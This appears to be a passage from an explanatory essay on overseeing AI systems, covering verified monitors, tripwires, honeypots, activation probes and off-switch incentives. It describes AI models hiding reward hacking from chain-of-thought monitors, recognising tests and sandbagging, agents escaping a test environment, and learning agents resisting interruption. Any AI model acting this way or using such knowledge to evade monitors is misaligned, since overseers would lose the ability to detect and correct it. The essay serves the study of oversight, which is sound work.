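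The monitor can be less strict if it takes the proposed command into account. Holding a speed of 20 m/s for half a second and then braking takes 10 + 40 = 50 m. With 52 m clear, the monitor could let the controller hold its speed but not accelerate fully.

This worst-case guarantee covers every command the controller could give, whether the controller is a careful driver, a random number generator or a superintelligence trying to crash the vehicle. The limit on acceleration is a capability bound, and the braking figure is a consequence prediction. If the track is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 65.4 m clear. A monitor still using the old figure would let the controller accelerate with 55 m clear, and the vehicle could hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s (33 km/h).

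The engineers could instead assume that the track is always icy and the vehicle can brake at only 1 m/s². The vehicle could brake at least that hard in any weather, but the monitor would need about 231 m of clear track before allowing full acceleration at 20 m/s. On a dry day, most of its interventions would be unnecessary.

In a variant called black-box Simplex, the monitor only needs to look about two steps ahead. Nora Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the monitor checks whether the backup could still recover, so nobody has to show that the advanced controller will always behave safely. She hopes a similar arrangement could control much more capable AI systems.

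### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general form of this approach with three parts. A world model describes how an AI system's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

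For the vehicle, the world model is the equations of motion and the figures for acceleration and braking. The specification is that the vehicle never hits an obstacle, and the verifier compares the stopping distance with the clear track ahead. In harder cases, an AI system that nobody understands could supply a proof for a small proof checker to verify.

A guarantee of this kind depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

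The model can include a set of possible behaviours for each person instead of an exact prediction, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. For example, the set for a pedestrian might include stepping into the road at any moment, with no probability given.

Allowing for a large set of behaviours makes the guarantee more reliable but the system less useful. Suppose a car has the same brakes as the vehicle on the track, and a pedestrian might step out 10 m ahead just after a check. If the car holds its speed until the next check and then brakes, it must have been travelling below about 28 km/h to stop in time. If the pedestrian might step out 1 m ahead, the car could barely move.

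An AI system could also hide something harmful in an answer that satisfies the specification. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that satisfies it. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its response conveys at most one bit. This is stricter than letting the system choose one well site out of eight. Most design problems have many acceptable solutions, so Ammann also proposes limiting how much information the choice of solution can carry.

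### Modelling bodies and minds

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has an adequate symbolic model of the things that matter most. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

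Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson says that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, especially simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed measurements of a real body as a starting point.

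People's reactions to what they read are another problem. The developer of a chatbot can't know whether someone will post its answer on social media or put it in a political speech, so they can't tell whose minds to model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that people may be unable to write accurate enough models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems by hand. They propose having AI systems learn or write these models, ideally in a form that experts can inspect.

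Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being precise, as long as the real outcome is always among those it allows for. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation. For example, to show that a virus can't infect people, she suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a whole body. If no pair would let the virus enter a cell, it can't infect anyone.

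She acknowledges that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. It would still require a great deal of biology. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a proposal of this kind would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The test also covers only one route to harm, a virus getting into a cell. It wouldn't detect another that Dickson mentions, inserting a harmful sequence directly into a cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

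Dalrymple and colleagues also give examples that need far less modelling, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The machine would only have to compare each order with a list, so it would offer no protection against a pathogen that an AI system had just invented.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI system is dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, someone must be able to model its world accurately. But the verifier's model has to cover every plan that could do harm, while an attacker needs to understand only one that works. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own model, or have no reason to trust it.

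Their other reply is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the beliefs down, but some strategies need fewer of them. The monitor on the track needs information about brakes and obstacles, whereas a monitor that approves political speeches would have to predict how millions of people will respond.

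One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. In the essay, Ammann grants that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

Another commenter called it risible to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. The commenter liked Ammann's plan to monitor systems after deployment, but thought the critiques essay wouldn't need monitoring if its guarantees were real. I don't think this last objection succeeds, because the guarantee holds only while the world behaves as the model allows, and a monitor can check whether it does. For example, if the vehicle slows less than expected when it brakes, the monitor can require a longer stopping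 distance from then on. This helps only if the vehicle brakes gently at some point before it needs to brake hard.

### A change of plan in 2025 and 2026

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple led it at first, and Ammann leads it now. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use advanced AI in safety-critical work with mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

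In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought improving the programme's modelling and proof tools would now achieve more than building specialised AI systems to use them. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that the programme moved £18 million from training AI models to these tools, cancelled the part that was to develop the AI systems, and made cybersecurity the first area of application. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

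The programme still aims to certify physical systems made up of a main controller, a monitor and a backup, but only once the tools have matured. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because programs run on processors that people designed and can describe exactly. An earlier American programme, HACMS, put verified software on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The verified parts withstood sustained attacks by testers.

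Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs sooner than with models of the world. The proofs that AI systems have since written for Signal and the 123 open-source libraries are strong evidence that finding proofs will not be the main obstacle to guaranteed safe AI, though they give no reason to think anyone can model a hospital or an economy. Ammann herself expects that as proofs become easier, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check.

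### Blocking what nobody can assess

If a monitor can't determine what an action would do, the cautious response is to block it, because blocking more actions never violates a safety property. Schneider points out that a policy forbidding every action satisfies every safety property but makes the system useless.

Blocking every action the world model doesn't cover loses more useful actions when the overseen system knows more than the people who built the model. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes to an electricity grid in a month, and the monitor's model covers 950 of them. The engineers didn't anticipate the other 50, which may include the best ideas. If 49 of these would save money and one would cause a blackout, the monitor has to block all 50. To recover the 49, the engineers have to understand the grid better, because they couldn't identify the change that causes the blackout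 just by learning to predict the AI's proposals.

Blocking an action can also do harm. If demand for electricity suddenly rises, a monitor that blocks a command to start another power station may cause a blackout. The shield on the water tank sometimes has to open the valve because the tank would otherwise run dry. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a ground vehicle usually can, so its backup controller must be able to land it.

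The monitor therefore needs a backup whose consequences someone has already worked out. Today a grid's engineers can fall back on the methods they used before they had AI. If they let the system redesign the grid until those methods no longer work, the monitor will have nothing safe to switch to.

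## Tripwires and shutdown

A monitor that blocks one dangerous action leaves the system running, and the system may next take a dangerous action that the monitor doesn't detect. A tripwire stops the whole system when certain signs appear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014), alongside other ways of limiting what an AI can do, such as restricting its abilities or the information it receives. *Superintelligence 13*, a summary of the book's chapter on these methods, describes tripwires as testing the system without its knowledge and shutting it down if it crosses some boundary.

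A tripwire has four parts: a signal, a threshold, an automatic response, and the time left between the alarm and the harm. Suppose a clinic keeps vaccines that spoil above 8°C. A sensor measures the fridge's temperature, and at 6°C it starts a backup cooler, which takes five minutes to work. If the main cooler fails, the fridge warms by a tenth of a degree per minute. That leaves 20 minutes, so the vaccines survive. If somebody leaves the door open and the fridge warms by a degree per minute, only two minutes are left, so the vaccines spoil. A threshold of 3°C would leave five minutes, but a healthy fridge often reaches 3°C. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to predict how fast things can go wrong.

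A tripwire can sometimes give people plenty of time to stop AI agents. The OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its current monitoring system, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes this statement and points out that the system wasn't running at the time. A day is long enough to stop the agents if someone responds to the alert. But OpenAI made this estimate after it knew how the attack had unfolded, and the next attack may give less warning.

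### Bait

The simplest tripwires respond to behaviour, such as an attempt to use a forbidden resource. A company could leave a file of fake administrator passwords on the server where an AI agent works, and have the server suspend the agent if it opens the file. Security engineers call this bait a honeypot. False alarms are rare if none of the agent's tasks could require the file.

Whoever sets the bait has to guess what a misbehaving agent would want. An agent that falsifies a calculation has no use for passwords, so it will never open a decoy password file. If nothing opens the file for a year, the company has learned something about password theft but very little about falsified calculations.

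### Capability thresholds

Developers also set tripwires on a model's capabilities. For example, they test how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they apply stronger safeguards if the result is high enough. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against such thresholds for weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

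The threshold has to be well below the dangerous level, because abilities can grow between tests. Suppose the length of the tasks that a developer's models can complete doubles every four months, and the developer tests them every six months. If a model is just under the threshold at one test, its successor at the next could complete tasks 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times as long. If the new safeguards then take two months to build, the factor is 2^(8/4) = 4, so the threshold should be at most a quarter of the dangerous level. If users could also double the task length by giving a model better tools than the testers did, the threshold should be at most an eighth of that level.

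This calculation relies on a forecast of progress, though not of anything a particular model will do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists possible sudden changes in ability with scale as a limitation of its assessment. Anthropic also reports updating its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. Better evidence about what is dangerous can be a good reason to revise a threshold, but a company that can move its own tripwire may be tempted to do so when a valuable model is about to cross it.

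### Why most alarms are false

An agent opening a bait file is one of the clearest signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a company runs ten million agent sessions a year, and one in 100,000 is harmful. Its monitor flags 95% of the harmful sessions and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

1. There are 100 harmful sessions, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
2. There are 9,999,900 harmless sessions, and the monitor flags about 10,000 of them.
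3. Of the roughly 10,095 alarms, 95 are real, or about one in 106.

If p is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the probability that an alarm is real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

A perfect detection rate would barely help. Only one alarm in 101 would be real, because there are so many harmless sessions that can set off false alarms.

If every alarm shuts down a session, the company loses about one session in a thousand. That may be acceptable for agents that write code, but not for one that runs a power station. The company could have a person review each alarm before shutting anything down. At ten minutes per alarm, this takes about 1,700 hours a year, and a reviewer who sees about a hundred false alarms for each real one may stop looking carefully. Review also delays the shutdown, which leaves less time to prevent the harm.

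The company can measure the false alarm rate by running the monitor on ordinary work. To measure the detection rate, it needs examples of harmful sessions, most of which it will have to stage. The 95% figure then applies to real misbehaviour only if that misbehaviour looks like the staged kind.

### Adding a second signal

Suppose a second monitor has the same error rates, and the company acts only when both monitors flag a session. If their errors are independent, they both flag about 90 of the 100 harmful sessions and about ten harmless ones. About nine in ten alarms are now real, but the company misses about ten harmful sessions instead of five.

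The monitors' errors may not be independent. Both might react to legitimate security work, such as when an engineer asks an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own network. If the second monitor flags even a tenth of the harmless sessions that the first one flags, the two produce about 1,000 joint false alarms, and only about 8% of their joint alarms are real.

The company has enough harmless sessions to measure this overlap, but far too few harmful ones to find out whether the two monitors miss the same sessions. Whether they do matters if the company acts when either monitor raises an alarm, which doubles the false alarms but should catch more of the harm. If the monitors failed independently, both would miss only 0.25% of harmful sessions, but whatever helps an agent deceive one monitor may also help it deceive the other.

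### Google's training accident

Many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Training can make this reasoning misleading, as Google discovered. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for illegitimate shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well.

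*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's report. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

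An overseer who only counted mentions of hacking would have thought the model was improving. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The accident happened in one small run, which Google didn't use for any released model, and at the end the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. But the run shows that a change in training can unintentionally stop a tripwire from working.

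Written reasoning may also become less informative without any penalty. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Reading a model's activations

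A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it works. A monitor can use these directly, whatever the model writes. The simplest such monitor, called a probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If three activations are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, and the weights are 1, 2 and −1, the score is 0.2 + 3 + 0.3 = 3.5. A probe with a threshold of 3 would raise an alarm. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on examples where they know whether the model was misbehaving.

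Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it in real time. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. However, *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough* describes experiments in which probes did worse on larger models, on harder tasks and on models that researchers had deliberately given a flaw. It also questions whether probes improve safety more than simpler methods that monitor behaviour.

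A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If every example of deception involves money, the probe may learn to detect money instead. Its designers therefore have to foresee what kinds of deception matter and collect varied examples of each.

A newer method doesn't require anyone to name the danger beforehand. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but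 didn't say so.

A person reading these descriptions can notice a problem nobody was looking for, but an automatic tripwire still needs a rule about which descriptions should stop the system. The descriptions may also be wrong, because training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with other methods.

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that the study of a model's internals has deep problems of its own, and that the claim that a deceptive system could fake its words but not its thoughts holds the study of behaviour to a stricter standard. Anthropic seems to take a similar view of its current tools. It already uses monitors that read activations, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

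### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model may also behave differently in tests, even if nobody programmed it to.

Suppose a model would misbehave at one in ten real opportunities, but it recognises nine in ten tests and always behaves well in those. In the remaining tests it misbehaves as often as it would in real use, so its overall rate in testing is 1%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 1% estimate more precise. Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises one and deliberately underperforms may stay below the threshold.

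Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, in an assessment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibilities that test awareness is more common than the company believes and that its models have stronger hidden abilities.

Researchers can sometimes estimate how much this matters. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on models' internals, praises Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with being tested and reran some of the tests. The model misbehaved somewhat more often, so its earlier good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the tests. This approach works only as far as the researchers have found the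 right activity to suppress.

Knowing about tripwires can also deter a model from misbehaving, as random audits can, if it wants to avoid being caught. A model that suspects every opportunity to misbehave is a test might behave well all the time, but only while it can't tell real opportunities from staged ones. If it later learned to tell them apart, it could misbehave despite a long record of good behaviour.

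### Learning from interruptions

Even a correct alarm is useless if the system can prevent the shutdown. Systems trained by trial and error might learn to do this without anyone intending it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), using the example of a robot that works in and around a warehouse.

Suppose the robot earns 7 points for sorting boxes indoors and 10 for fetching a box from outside. It rains on half of its trips outside, and when it does, the owner interrupts the robot at the door and brings it back in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days. If it discovered how to jam the owner's remote control, it would learn to do so, because trips outside would earn 10 points again.

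Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Two standard methods, called Sarsa and Q-learning, differ in how they value the moment when the robot reaches the door:

- Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, including the owner's interruptions. The average value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.
- Q-learning uses the best action available, whether or not the robot gets to take it. The value is max(10, 0) = 10.

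With Q-learning, the robot still prefers to go outside, and jamming the remote control does not raise its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a Q-learning agent eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. They call such agents safely interruptible, and showed that a small change to Sarsa gives it the same property.

The owner must let some trips go ahead, or the robot will never learn what fetching a box is worth. The theorem also describes only what the robot does after a great deal of learning, and it assumes that the robot has no goals except the ones it learns from these rewards. Developers often train language models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the actions the model took, so the result for Q-learning doesn't automatically apply to those models.

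### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analyzes when a system would choose to leave its off switch working. In its model, a robot is considering an action worth some amount u to a person, but the robot doesn't know u. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20.

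1. If the robot acts at once, the average result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.
2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0.
3. If it lets the person decide, and the person knows the value of u, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't. The average result is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

A robot that wants what the person wants therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. For any beliefs about u, if the person always decides correctly,

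E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

where E means the average according to the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of letting the person decide, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options.

People make mistakes, however. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, letting them decide is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e = 7 − 13e, which is still better than acting at once if e is below about 46%. Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 9.7, and letting the person decide is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot should let them decide only if e is below about 2%. A robot that is very confident, rightly or wrongly, has little reason to accept correction from a fallible person.

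The argument also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is good for the person. If it has some other aim, the person's judgment is of no use to it, and a working switch is only a risk. Overseers install tripwires largely in case a system has acquired such an aim, so they can't rely on the system to keep the switch working.

Overseers can instead put the switch where the system can't interfere with it, for example in a separate machine that cuts the power. This replaces the assumption about the system's incentives with one about its capabilities: it must be unable to tamper with that machine, persuade its operator to disable it, or copy itself to a computer with a different power supply before the alarm. The overseer also has to know what a sudden stop would do. If an agent is halfway through moving a bank's accounts to a new database, cutting the power could leave some customers with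 two balances and others with none.
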